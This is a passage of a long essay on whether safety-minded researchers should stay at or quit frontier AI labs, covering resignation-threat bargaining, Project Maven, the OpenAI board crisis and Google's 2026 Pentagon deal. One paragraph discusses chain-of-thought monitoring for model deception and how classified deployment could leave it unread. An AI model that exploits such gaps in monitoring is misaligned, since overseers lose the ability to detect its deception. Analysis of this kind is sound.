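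The old terms made it harder for staff to resign and then say why, which is the most useful combination in Hirschman's scheme. They also made the public record misleading, since outsiders who saw few complaints from former staff might have concluded that there was little to complain about. Removing the clause took away the largest penalty for speaking, but smaller deterrents remained, such as the wish to keep old friends or to be hired again in a small industry.

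Users of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, have debated whether researchers at frontier labs should publicly back a halt to development. Supporters argue that silence misinforms people. If hundreds of lab researchers privately think a halt would be wise but none says so, a legislator will reasonably assume that the people who know most are comfortable with continued development.

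Researchers also have reasonable grounds for keeping their political views to themselves. Readers may take a researcher's political statement for the company's, or start to treat her technical results as campaigning. Colleagues who disagree may stop showing her unfinished work. She may also not favour a halt, in which case her silence doesn't hide support for one. These are reasons not to lead a campaign, but they don't justify a vague answer when a legislator or journalist asks what she thinks, because at that point reserve begins to mislead.

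Insiders can be more outspoken than the objection suggests. Carlsmith published his doubts about the whole industry in the essay announcing his move to Anthropic. While still working at Google, Kirsch publicly called the protections in the Pentagon contract "meaningless weasel words". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes Turner's complaint that they were "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". However, Kirsch and Turner both later resigned, so their remarks may show only what people say when they are already close to leaving.

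Leaving does not reliably make people bolder. Turner most harshly criticizes famous scientists who had no employer at a frontier lab to fear. Geoffrey Hinton had quit Google to speak freely, and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI scientist, worked outside the industry. Both had signed a call for red lines that named autonomous weapons. According to Turner, neither made a public statement when the Pentagon pressured Anthropic. He suspects this was partly because they feared the Trump administration, and resigning from a company does not protect anyone from the administration.

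### Help the company gets either way

The remaining objection would hold even if insiders won most of their arguments. Critics including Joe Rogero, Remmelt Ellen and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argue that even people who join a frontier lab for safety reasons strengthen it. These employees may speed up its model development, make it easier to recruit others, and give it an unearned reputation for care.

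Safety research can speed up a company because much of it makes products better. A method that gets a model to reliably follow instructions reduces the risk of an accident, but it also makes the model easier to sell, including to an army. Safety-minded staff can also attract recruits by their example. A young researcher who is uneasy about Larkfield will find it easier to accept an offer if someone she admires already works there, and she may then work on something unrelated to safety.

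Thomson saw how an institution can use its doubters to gain credibility. As opposition to the war grew, the White House assigned them to public relations, because people who shared the critics' worries were best at reassuring the critics. One colleague, whom Thomson describes as a brilliant and humane doubter, spent three quarters of his working days drafting replies to important critics and meeting delegations of Quakers, clergymen and academics. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet titled *Why Vietnam*. He fought to add a question mark to the title and lost. This work freed the officials who had no doubts to get on with the war. A lab benefits in a similar way when it sends its most worried scientist to reassure legislators, even if everything she says is true.

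A safety researcher can reply that her own results outweigh the help, as they could in the earlier calculation. That depends on whether the company's customers keep the safeguards she builds. Axios reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. A filter that took a team a year to build might therefore be switched off for the customer with the most dangerous uses.

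Many current models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and trained staff can read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is deceiving its users. Turner expects any credible argument that Google's models are safe to rely heavily on this monitoring. He believes the military will run Gemini in secure data centres with no connection to Google, where by default nobody with the right training will read the model's reasoning. He is guessing about the set-up, and he hopes the armed forces will develop the expertise themselves. If they don't, a researcher who improved this monitoring will have helped make the model fit to sell without protecting anyone where protection is most needed.

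A company gains credibility from hiring safety researchers only if outsiders already trust them to worry about the risks. Few people have that reputation, so "someone else would do the job anyway" is a weak defence for lending a company credibility. A well-known safety researcher might therefore do more harm by joining than an unknown one who does the same work. She can also do more good by leaving, if she explains why, because she takes some of the credibility with her.

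People often confuse whether an insider changes a company's decisions with whether her work strengthens the company. A well-known scientist at an AI company might win a month's delay on every release and still do harm on balance, if her methods made each model more capable and her reputation attracted fifty engineers. The objection that insiders have no influence would apply to her only if she hadn't really won those delays. An engineer who protects the models from theft adds almost nothing to their capabilities, and she can reply to the same objection that she never claimed to influence the company's decisions.

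## Staying on stated conditions, and when a threat to leave works

Some insiders stay but say in advance what would make them leave. They accept that safety work and a say in decisions can justify a job at a frontier lab, but don't want to end up like Thomson's colleagues, who always found a reason to wait. Hassabis gave similar advice in a 2019 interview quoted in *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020): "the best thing AI researchers can do is vote with their feet". He thought researchers had a lot of individual power because they were in short supply.

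80,000 Hours also advises staff to be ready to quit. It tells them to watch for changes in their own jobs, because it has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing roles to try out for other work. But being ready to leave won't change the company's decisions unless managers know about it.

### Private and public conditions

Suppose a researcher at Larkfield decides to resign if the company sells a model for choosing military targets without human approval. She could write this down and give the note to a friend. The note would make it harder for her to forget her decision, but it can't influence managers who don't know about it. If she tells her manager privately, Larkfield can change course without appearing to give in. But the manager can also ignore the conversation, or move to another job without telling anyone about it.

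Publishing the condition makes it more believable, because she would damage her reputation by failing to follow through. Colleagues who agree with her can also find her. But Larkfield may stop inviting her to the meetings she hoped to influence, and it learns exactly how far it can go without losing her.

Critics object that people reinterpret their conditions when it is time to act on them. Larkfield will probably sign a general contract that doesn't rule out targeting, rather than announce that it is selling a targeting system, and the researcher can tell herself that her condition hasn't been met. By then she may also have a mortgage and shares that vest the following year. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers about ethical concerns at work and interviewed 21 of them. One interviewee said that people with dependants or medical conditions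 can talk themselves into believing they have no choice.

She can make this harder by describing an event that other people could recognise. For example, she might promise to resign within thirty days if Larkfield signs a military contract that doesn't require human approval of each target, or if it won't let a colleague she trusts read the contract. The second part matters because the contract may be secret. She could also ask a friend outside the company to judge whether the condition has been met.

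A precise condition has the weakness Hassabis saw in charters, because she has to write it before she knows what will happen. It might require her to resign over a harmless contract and fail to cover something worse that Larkfield does. She could allow herself to change the condition, as long as she explains the change to the people who heard the original.

### A simple bargaining model

Suppose ten researchers at Larkfield threaten to leave together if the company makes a particular sale. The threat should deter Larkfield if:

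**chance of departure × cost of losing them > gain from going ahead**

The chance of departures is the managers' estimate, regardless of what the researchers privately intend. It includes only departures the sale would cause, so a researcher who is already leaving for a start-up cannot use leaving as a threat. The gain is how much more Larkfield would earn by going ahead with the sale than by doing as the researchers ask.

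If Larkfield gains 10 by not backing down but loses 30 if the staff leave, the threat works only if the chance of their leaving is above one third. At a chance of 0.5, Larkfield expects to lose 15 to gain 10, so it should back down. The table shows how this result changes. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Chance of departure | Cost of losing them | Expected loss | Gain from going ahead | Larkfield's better choice |
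|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 30 | 15 | 10 | Back down |
| After an unkept pledge | 0.1 | 30 | 3 | 10 | Go ahead |
| Staff are easy to replace | 0.5 | 12 | 6 | 10 | Go ahead |
| Bonuses keep half the team | 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 8 | Go ahead |
| Customer would accept a binding term | 0.5 | 30 | 15 | 2 | Add the term |
| Customer will accept no binding term | 0.5 | 30 | 15 | 10 | Walk away |
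| Customer also punishes a refusal | 0.5 | 30 | 15 | 35 | Sign |

Managers have good reason to doubt any threat to resign, because once Larkfield has made the sale, the researchers can't reverse it by leaving and would lose their pay. Their threat is more credible if they have savings or another job offer, or if they care about being believed next time. If they made a similar pledge last year and stayed when Larkfield crossed the line, they would have lost credibility, as Turner warns, and managers might now put the chance of their leaving at 0.1. The expected loss would then fall to 3, and Larkfield would go ahead with the sale unless losing the team cost more than 100.

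If Larkfield can hire equally good researchers within a few months, its loss from the team leaving might be only 12. The threat then works only if the chance of departure is above 83%, and if the loss fell below 10, even a certain departure wouldn't deter the company. Widder and colleagues heard of one engineer who turned down a contract on ethical grounds, after which the company hired someone else. They also heard of another who thought his resignation had probably doomed a project because nobody else on it was a competent software developer.

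Whether the researchers' threat works also depends on the customer. Suppose the sale is worth 10 to Larkfield without restrictions and 8 with a binding requirement for human approval. If the researchers ask only for that requirement, Larkfield gains 2 by refusing them, so a chance above about 7% that they leave is enough to change its mind. If the customer will accept no binding term, Larkfield must either sign without one or lose the sale. The researchers are then asking it to give up the full 10, and the chance that they leave must be above one third. If the customer would also do 25 worth of damage to Larkfield's other business for turning the sale down, signing is worth 35 more than refusing, and Larkfield would sign even if it were certain to lose the whole team.

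The model leaves out some things that managers care about. They may refuse a request they could easily grant because they fear that giving in will encourage others. The manager who earns a bonus on the sale also may not have to replace the team.

### Acting together

Most employees have little leverage alone. If one researcher's departure would do Larkfield only 1 unit of harm, the company can ignore her even if she is certain to leave. Losing all ten researchers would do far more than ten times as much harm, because nobody who could run the project would remain.

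The ten also have to link their decisions. If each had a 50% chance of leaving and decided independently, the chance that all ten would leave would be about 1 in 1,000. Each could sign a promise to leave if at least eight of the others do. Someone outside the company would hold the signed promises and reveal the names only when enough people had signed. Nobody would then have to resign alone, and Larkfield couldn't single out the first person to sign.

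Larkfield could still divide the researchers by paying some of them to stay. Suppose it offers five of them a retention bonus of 0.4 each, or 2 in total, payable a year after the sale. If the other five leave, Larkfield loses only 6, because those who took the bonus can keep the project going. The bonuses and the loss together come to at most 8, which is less than the gain of 10.

A strike has some advantages over resignation. Strikers can return to work and strike again, whereas a person can resign from a job only once. A strike also avoids the problem Hirschman saw in the declining school, because the most concerned staff stay. But a one-day strike may barely delay a year-long research project. American labour law also protects strikes over pay and conditions more clearly than protests about what an employer sells. In November 2018, 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for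 a day to protest about sexual harassment. Belfield says the walkout helped to end Google's practice of making full-time staff take disputes to private arbitration.

Staff can also refuse a particular task. A hospital software engineer told Widder and colleagues that he thought a rushed update would endanger patients, so he dared his manager to write him up or fire him. Management reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Other engineers asked to move to a different project, and one company let anyone decline military work. Reassignment satisfies the employee's conscience but may not affect the project. One engineer said he hadn't stopped the project he left but hadn't contributed to it either.

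Tech workers have mostly chosen methods that require less sacrifice. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) classifies 150 collective actions on ethical issues from an archive of mainly English-language news reports, and counts 73 letters and petitions but only 11 protest strikes. Signing a letter requires little sacrifice, so it doesn't show that the signers would leave, but it can help organisers find out how much support they have. The paper draws on the labour organiser Jane McAlevey, who recommends testing participation with small actions before attempting a large one. She also warns that "high concession costs require high power", meaning that workers need more leverage to win larger concessions.

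A pledge can succeed even if its signers have little leverage, as long as companies give up little by agreeing. In December 2016, tech workers began circulating the Never Again pledge, refusing to help build databases that would identify people by race, religion or national origin. Donald Trump had said during his campaign that he would create a database of Muslims in the United States. The pledge drew 2,843 signatures, and companies including Google, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft made similar commitments. The administration didn't pursue a registry. Boag and colleagues count this as a success, but the companies gave up very little, because they were refusing to build something the government had not yet ordered. The pledge's success doesn't show that its signers could have made a company abandon a valuable contract.

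### Project Maven

Google employees made the company give up a contract in 2018. That March, they learned that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. According to Boag and colleagues, about 4,000 of them signed a petition asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. Executives discussed the issue with some of the employees who wrote the petition while other staff watched, but this didn't calm the protest. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several employees resigned.

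Nine influential engineers also refused to build an "air gap", which would physically separate machines holding government data from Google's other machines. Google needed it to compete for secure government contracts. In June, Google said it would not renew the Maven contract when it expired the following year, and a week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In October, it stopped competing for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth $10 billion. Google said it couldn't be sure that JEDI would fit its principles, and that parts of the work fell outside its government certifications.

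Maven was worth only $9 million, very little to Google. The company had more to gain from later contracts such as JEDI, and many people saw Maven as a trial run for that one. This may explain why the nine engineers mattered so much. A threat to resign gives a company more to lose by going ahead, but their refusal, which didn't require resigning, also reduced what Google could gain, because it was less likely to win secure contracts without the air gap. Bad publicity could also put off the consumers Google depended on, and the Pentagon did not punish the company for leaving. This fits the bargaining model, but outsiders don't know how executives weighed the petition against the refusal or the bad press.

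Belfield suggests that the staff may also have succeeded because Google's management and the government thought they were the only two parties to the negotiation, and so hadn't prepared for a third whose agreement they needed. If so, part of the staff's advantage was surprise, which they are unlikely to have again.

The employees won a decision that Google could reverse. By August 2018, staff were opposing another secret project, a censored search engine for China called Dragonfly. Two of them wrote anonymously that "individual employees organizing against the latest dubious project cannot be our only safeguard". They were asking for something closer to a binding commitment, so that they wouldn't have to win the same kind of argument repeatedly.

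### The OpenAI board crisis

In November 2023, OpenAI staff threatened to leave in order to reverse a decision by the non-profit board that was supposed to supervise the company. The board controlled OpenAI's business and could dismiss its chief executive. On 17 November, four of the six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but they gave the public few details. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, unless the directors brought Altman back and resigned. OpenAI announced an agreement for his return on 22 November, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

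Almost every part of the bargaining model favoured the staff. If they had left, OpenAI would have had hardly anyone to build or run its products. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they could leave without losing their income. They also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The signers therefore didn't face the choice between their money and their cause that researchers usually face when they object to a profitable contract.

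The directors had a legal power that Altman couldn't remove, but they couldn't make staff stay without him. 80,000 Hours observes that Altman seemed willing to take the staff to Microsoft, where OpenAI's non-profit mission would no longer bind them. If the board had held firm, it might have kept control of a company with almost no staff while the same people carried on the same work elsewhere. Even a governing body with a veto therefore needs enough staff support to survive using it. The directors might have won more support by explaining their reasons, though they might have had legal or confidentiality reasons for saying little.

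Safety-minded outsiders had hoped that board seats would give them influence over OpenAI. In 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the deal. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the grant's benefit to come from this partnership, especially the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, joined that year and was one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman.

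The crisis doesn't show whether the grant was a good idea. Karnofsky had left two years earlier, and he may have influenced decisions that outsiders never heard about. But Open Philanthropy's financial leverage had shrunk long before 2023. A funder that provides $10 million a year can threaten to withdraw while the organisation is small, but that threat is much weaker after Microsoft invests $1 billion, as it did in 2019. The vote that came with the board seat lasted longer than the financial leverage, but when the directors used their votes in 2023, they lost.

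Staff who can influence a company by threatening to leave may not use that power as outsiders would wish. *Shaping AI from within* (Selling and Strimling, 2026) finds that AI developers' values differ significantly from the public's. A threat to leave by 700 people saved a popular chief executive's job, but the same threat may not work for 30 researchers who want a release delayed.

### How willing staff are to leave

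There is some evidence that AI workers leave over ethics more often than other tech workers do. Belfield cites a small British survey suggesting that 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers. The survey dates from 2019, when the field was smaller, and it doesn't show whether the companies changed anything afterwards.

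More recent survey evidence suggests that most software developers would go along with work they might object to. *A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) analysed answers collected in mid-2024 from 421 developers in and around Silicon Valley. Eighty-one per cent said that their chief executive's or founder's personal beliefs influenced their products a great deal or a fair amount. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes what appears to be the same survey. It reports that 74% would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as a security tool that watches citizens, and that over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. The question was general, and a developer might accept some surveillance tools and refuse others. Few respondents can have had the leverage of a leading AI researcher.

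Widder and colleagues found that money and immigration status affected whether engineers acted on their concerns. Some found it easier to act because they had savings or no dependants. Others relied on their employer for the right to stay in the country and might have only a short time to find another job if they left. One interviewee had tried to organise a union but was doing it alone. The researchers recruited people who had ethical concerns, so they can't tell how common these experiences are. But the interviews suggest that a fund for people who resign, or help with visas, could make a threat to leave more credible without changing anyone's opinions.

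Staff who lose a protest may still be better organised for the next one. *Unlikely Organizers* (Tan, Luka and Mazo, 2025) found that when tech workers took part in activism on social issues, workers at the same company were more likely to organise over their own employment six months to a year later. The paper argues that protest creates solidarity among participants and conflict with management. *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), based on interviews with organisers, found that most campaigns put pay and job security first, though many organisers saw ethical responsibility as part of the same struggle. A union formed over pay could give researchers a way to act together on safety, but its other members might not want to use their leverage on it.

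### Whether that power has waned

Belfield's 2020 assessment was fairly optimistic. He reviewed activism by AI researchers and other tech workers from 2013 to 2019 and applied five factors that labour economists use to explain bargaining power. He thought four favoured AI workers: their companies' products needed constant maintenance and often depended on consumers, the work required rare skills, demand for staff exceeded supply, and workers were fairly committed to acting together. He thought the fifth, the structure of bargaining, favoured employers, because few tech workers belonged to unions and many had signed confidentiality agreements. Boag and colleagues criticise Belfield for relying on a handful of famous cases and not explaining convincingly why some campaigns succeed and others fail.

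Belfield also identified changes that could weaken the workers' position. Universities were training more people in AI, companies might need fewer rare skills as they moved from research to applying it, and a larger workforce might have less of a shared culture. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a survey of computer science students in Canada and the United States, suggests that employers would have little trouble replacing a few junior staff who resigned. Sixty-five per cent of respondents had applied to at least one large technology company. On average, they ranked pay first and ethical concerns last among the listed job factors, though a student who ranks ethics last may still refuse some work.

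Organising at Google has become harder since Maven. A former employee who resigned over that project told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers across the industry, and that companies wanted to put money into AI and thought it might replace engineers. She said Google had also shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the protest. When staff opposed the company's new Pentagon deal in 2026, their open letter got around a thousand signatures, about a quarter as many as the Maven petition. A Google DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the deal because the company had never clearly told them. Some staff may therefore not have signed because they hadn't heard of the deal, while others may have been afraid or agreed with management.

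Leading researchers are probably in a stronger position than these changes suggest. The pay packages that Brookings reported for standout researchers imply that companies still found them very hard to replace in early 2025. Laying off ordinary engineers doesn't make it easier to replace someone who knows how to improve the best models. Power may have become more concentrated, with managers less worried than before by a petition from a thousand employees. A joint threat to leave from twenty leading researchers could still worry them a great deal, but a company can also justify large retention bonuses most easily for those researchers.

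Refusing also meant risking much more than it had in 2018, when Google could leave Maven, a $9 million contract, and keep its other business. By May 2026, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to Google's, and Anthropic was fighting in court over the Pentagon's response to its refusal. Staff who wanted Google to refuse therefore needed a stronger threat than the one that worked in 2018.

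## The Pentagon deal at Google

When DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014, the agreement ruled out military and intelligence uses of its technology, according to a statement by Hassabis that Turner quotes. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini for classified work. Much of what outsiders know about the preceding months comes from Turner, who spent them trying to prevent the deal. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he quotes private remarks only with permission and asks readers to take into account that they can't check his descriptions. Journalists reported on the petition he organised, the legal brief he promoted and the main terms of the deal, but his account is the only source for his dealings with Dean, Hassabis and Google's policy staff.

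### What the Pentagon demanded

In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the contracts, based on documents that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

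The "all lawful use" demand comes from the Department of War (2026) memo in which Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth set out his AI strategy on 9 January. He wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into the Pentagon's contracts for AI services within 180 days, a deadline Turner puts at 8 July. The order applied to officials, but a company that rejected the language could expect to lose its Pentagon business. One project in the memo would develop AI agents for tasks ranging from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to striking it.

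The Pentagon's own lawyers are the first to judge whether a use is lawful. Turner told colleagues this was inadequate for two reasons. The Pentagon had declared its strikes on boats off Venezuela lawful, though they had killed more than 150 people, most of whom he thought were probably innocent fishermen. He also argued that AI could legally profile people on a huge scale because legislators had not written surveillance law with AI in mind.

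The Pentagon has said it has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon for defense works*. If so, it would have given up little by promising not to do either. It might still have refused because a vague limit could cause disputes during an operation, or it didn't want suppliers deciding what the armed forces may do.

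Google had already made some concessions to the Pentagon by the time its staff organised. In February, Turner cited press reports that the company had accepted "all lawful purposes" terms for unclassified work and was close to accepting them for classified work.

### The pledge, the petition and the brief

The 2018 Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge calls on governments to outlaw weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Because such laws didn't exist, its signers promised in the meantime to "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using these weapons. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation. Hassabis, his co-founder Shane Legg, Dean, Raia Hadsell and Jay Yagnik, all senior people at Google, signed as individuals.

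Turner's campaign began with a different issue. After officers of the Department of Homeland Security killed two people in January 2026, he wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies responsible. He doubted that Google would care if a hundred ordinary engineers resigned, but thought it would care a great deal about losing Dean. On 9 February, he wrote to Dean, who suggested emailing Hassabis, Sundar Pichai (Google's chief executive) and Thomas Kurian (its cloud chief). None of the three replied, but Dean agreed to have lunch with Turner.

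Later that month, the Pentagon gave Anthropic until 27 February to drop its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Turner urged colleagues on an internal discussion channel to support Anthropic, and more than 125 of them reacted with a heart. He noted who they were and approached them privately about a petition to Dean. The petition gathered about 250 signatures within a day or two. According to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, the signers asked Dean to "do everything in your power" to stop a deal that crossed their red lines.

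Anthropic refused the demand, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, which barred military contractors from using its products in their Pentagon work. Anthropic sued. In March, the non-profit Protect Democracy organised an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders advise a court, and AI researchers from competing companies signed it. Turner says he was responsible for eight of the 18 signatures from Google DeepMind, and that he approached Dean, who signed. Turner also urged Google's lawyers to file a brief for the company, warning that the government could later use the same threat against Google. Microsoft filed one, but Google didn't.

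On 18 March, The New York Times reported that Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google. The officials had in mind both the brief and Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, and a former official said some in the administration feared that Google might sign and then back out again. Turner takes some credit for this hesitation, and he probably deserves some, since he recruited nearly half of the DeepMind signers. But the officials were anonymous, they already distrusted Google because of Maven, and the two sides reached a deal within six weeks. The protest may even have made the Pentagon less willing to accept limits, since a customer that expects a supplier to back out has reason to insist on terms that stop the supplier from interfering.

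### Turner's framework

Turner thought Dean would need a specific proposal, because Pichai might answer a general objection with vague promises. He used vacation days to write 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules, which he later published as *A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Military AI*. He wanted Google to insist on two standards:

- Google's AI would not be part of a system that selects and attacks targets without appropriate human control over each attack. Missile defence, logistics and research would be exempt, and a neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would check compliance.
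- Google's AI would not turn bulk data into intelligence on individuals unless they were already identified subjects of an investigation. This would protect people of every nationality, with extra protection for anyone in the United States.

If a customer demanded "all lawful use", Google would ask to see the legal memoranda justifying the intended uses, and refuse any use that failed its standards.

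A review body of seven senior staff, two of them from Google's cloud business, would advise on defence contracts. The chief scientist, who was Dean at the time, would appoint its members. They could delay a contract by at most ten days. Google could overrule them, but a yearly report to all its AI employees would disclose that it had done so. Management could dissolve the body only if it gave notice and revealed any unresolved findings that Google was breaking the rules.

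The two standards would have bound the Pentagon if it had signed them. The review body would have had much less force, because Google could overrule or close it as long as the company told its staff. Turner accepts that the whole structure depended on a reasonable chief scientist staying long enough to appoint the members. Dean left in August, so his successor would have filled any later vacancies.

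Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and proposed that Dean head the review body. Dean didn't take up the idea, and Turner gives no other details of the conversation. On 1 April, Turner sent the framework to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Neither responded until Turner sent a reminder, when one referred him to more junior colleagues. They seemed enthusiastic but said he wouldn't hear back for months. Turner pointed out the July deadline and asked the senior staff to tell Hassabis what they thought either way. He also offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions, but they never replied.

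A Google spokesperson later said the company had been receptive to Turner's ideas, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*, a Romanian summary of a Business Insider article. The junior staff's enthusiasm would fit that description, but it didn't lead to a decision. Turner acknowledges that the senior staff may have had a legitimate reason he didn't know about. For example, they may have known the Pentagon would reject any limits, which would have made an evaluation seem pointless.

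### The deal

On 27 April, organisers released a letter urging Pichai to keep Google's AI out of classified military work. Hundreds of AI researchers had signed it, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Turner put the total at more than 600. He thought some classified work was acceptable, but he signed because he preferred a full ban to no limit. The 600 signers were about 0.3% of Google's nearly 195,000 employees, but a larger share of the people who build its AI.

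That night, the technology news site The Information reported that Google had already signed. Turner found out at 11:45 p.m. from a group chat. Deccan Herald's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon* reports that a Google spokesperson described the agreement as an amendment to the company's existing contract. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements covering AI on classified networks.

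The public therefore has official confirmation of the deal but not of its wording. The Information relied on one person familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not at first verify its report. In September, Biddle was still waiting for the government to release Google's classified-network contract. The table applies the three tests to the reported terms, though other clauses in the contract could strengthen or weaken them.

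| Reported term | Who can enforce it | Who can change it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control" | Nobody, as far as is known | Google and the Pentagon together | No reported penalty |
| Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions | The Pentagon | Google and the Pentagon together | The Pentagon could reject an attempted veto as having no basis in the contract |
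| Google must help adjust safety settings and filters when the government asks | The Pentagon | Google and the Pentagon together | Probably the ordinary remedies for breach of contract |

The Pentagon presumably can't delete the first term on its own, but it has little reason to, because the term doesn't stop it from doing anything. The term uses "should", like Clause A in the invented pair earlier, and Google has no reported right to suspend the service. The preceding words, that the system "is not intended for" these uses, describe a purpose and don't prohibit anything. Google could cite them if the Pentagon misused Gemini and critics blamed the company.

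The phrase "without appropriate human oversight and control" weakens the sentence further. It may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the parties don't object even in principle to mass surveillance of Americans under appropriate oversight. The sentence also covers only domestic surveillance, so it doesn't protect people abroad.

Turner's framework also used the word "appropriate", but it required human control over each attack and assigned an auditor to check. Under Google's deal, the Pentagon apparently decides for itself what is appropriate. Even if the Pentagon followed its own published policy on autonomous weapons, it could change that policy. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, a presidential memorandum known as NSPM-11 requires the Pentagon to update its main directive on these weapons within 90 days and review it every year.

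Press summaries can make the sentence sound stronger than it is. Dennis (2026), citing the BBC, writes in *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* that the government may not use the tools for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate oversight. An employee who read only that summary could reasonably think Google had won a prohibition.

The second term denies Google a veto over "lawful" decisions, so the company might still be able to object to an unlawful one. But it would have to find out about the decision, which is difficult on classified networks, and dispute the government's view of the law, which few suppliers would want to do with a large customer.

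The third term may matter most in practice. A filter can block a request as it is made, even if nobody at Google hears about it. If Gemini refused to pick targets, the Pentagon could ask Google to help change the settings. Some changes would be sensible. For example, a bomb-disposal team needs answers about explosives that a consumer chatbot should refuse to give. But there is no report that Google has the right to refuse a change it thinks is dangerous.

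### Google's defence

Google told Reuters that it supports the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It called providing access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms "a responsible approach to supporting national security". Geo News' *Google signs deal with Pentagon allowing use of its AI services* (2026) reports that a spokesperson told NBC Google was proud to take part, and that an anonymous US official called the agreement similar to those with OpenAI and xAI. Turner thinks Google's terms are weaker than OpenAI's.

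Hassabis made a case for military work in general, not the classified deal in particular, in an interview after Google revised its AI principles in 2025. He said the world had become more dangerous and nobody could take it for granted that democratic values would win. He therefore thought Google should work with governments, as long as a project's benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm and the company respected international law and human rights.

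This position is stronger than its critics usually allow. Voters can remove a government but not the chief executive of Google, so it is reasonable to want elected officials and courts to decide how the armed forces use a technology. Cameron Chell, who runs the drone maker Draganfly, told Dennis that holding back would be irresponsible because adversaries are developing military AI as fast as they can. The Pentagon also had other suppliers, so if Google had refused, another company would probably have done much of the same work. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that in August the Pentagon added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to a staff portal that already offered Gemini.

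Turner replies that Google could support democracies and still decline particular uses. He also objects that Hassabis's test isn't a principle, because a principle is meant to stop people from reasoning their way past a limit when the benefits look large. And he asks how Google can weigh benefits against harms if it doesn't know what the Pentagon will do with Gemini. Google could answer that it judges the customer as a whole, as a truck manufacturer does when it sells to an army without approving each journey. But then the decision depends on how far Google trusts the government in office, and some Google staff didn't trust this one.

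### The people who left

Sofia Liguori, who worked on electricity grids at DeepMind, stopped work the day after the deal became public, using sick leave and holiday for what she called a personal sick-out (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). In May, DeepMind workers sought union recognition. They wanted Google to restore its promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds (Paul, 2026, *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*).

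Turner left on 9 June without another job. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, also resigned that month. TechRadar's *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* takes its headline from the title of his farewell letter. He argued that the US government had repeatedly called its actions lawful when they broke international law, and he criticised Google for abandoning its climate goals. According to TechSpot, he thought very good people remained at Google but had less and less influence on its direction. When Turner published his essay in July, Mayrhofer was the only other person he knew of who had left over the deal.

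In August, the month Dean left, Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman of Google DeepMind. No public evidence ties either change to the Pentagon deal.

On 21 October, the BBC reported that several more people, including Liguori and Kirsch, had recently left DeepMind or were about to leave because of Google's military contracts. Kirsch called current models "not robust enough" for military uses, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. He also thought Google's oversight was inadequate for safely developing AI far more capable than people, according to a Romanian account of the BBC report, Știrile ProTV's *Val de demisii la Google din cauza contractelor militare pentru inteligența artificială*. He saw the contract as evidence of how Google might handle later, more dangerous decisions.

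Google answered that it follows a consistent process for reviewing public-sector contracts. It did not respond to further questions from Dennis around the start of December.

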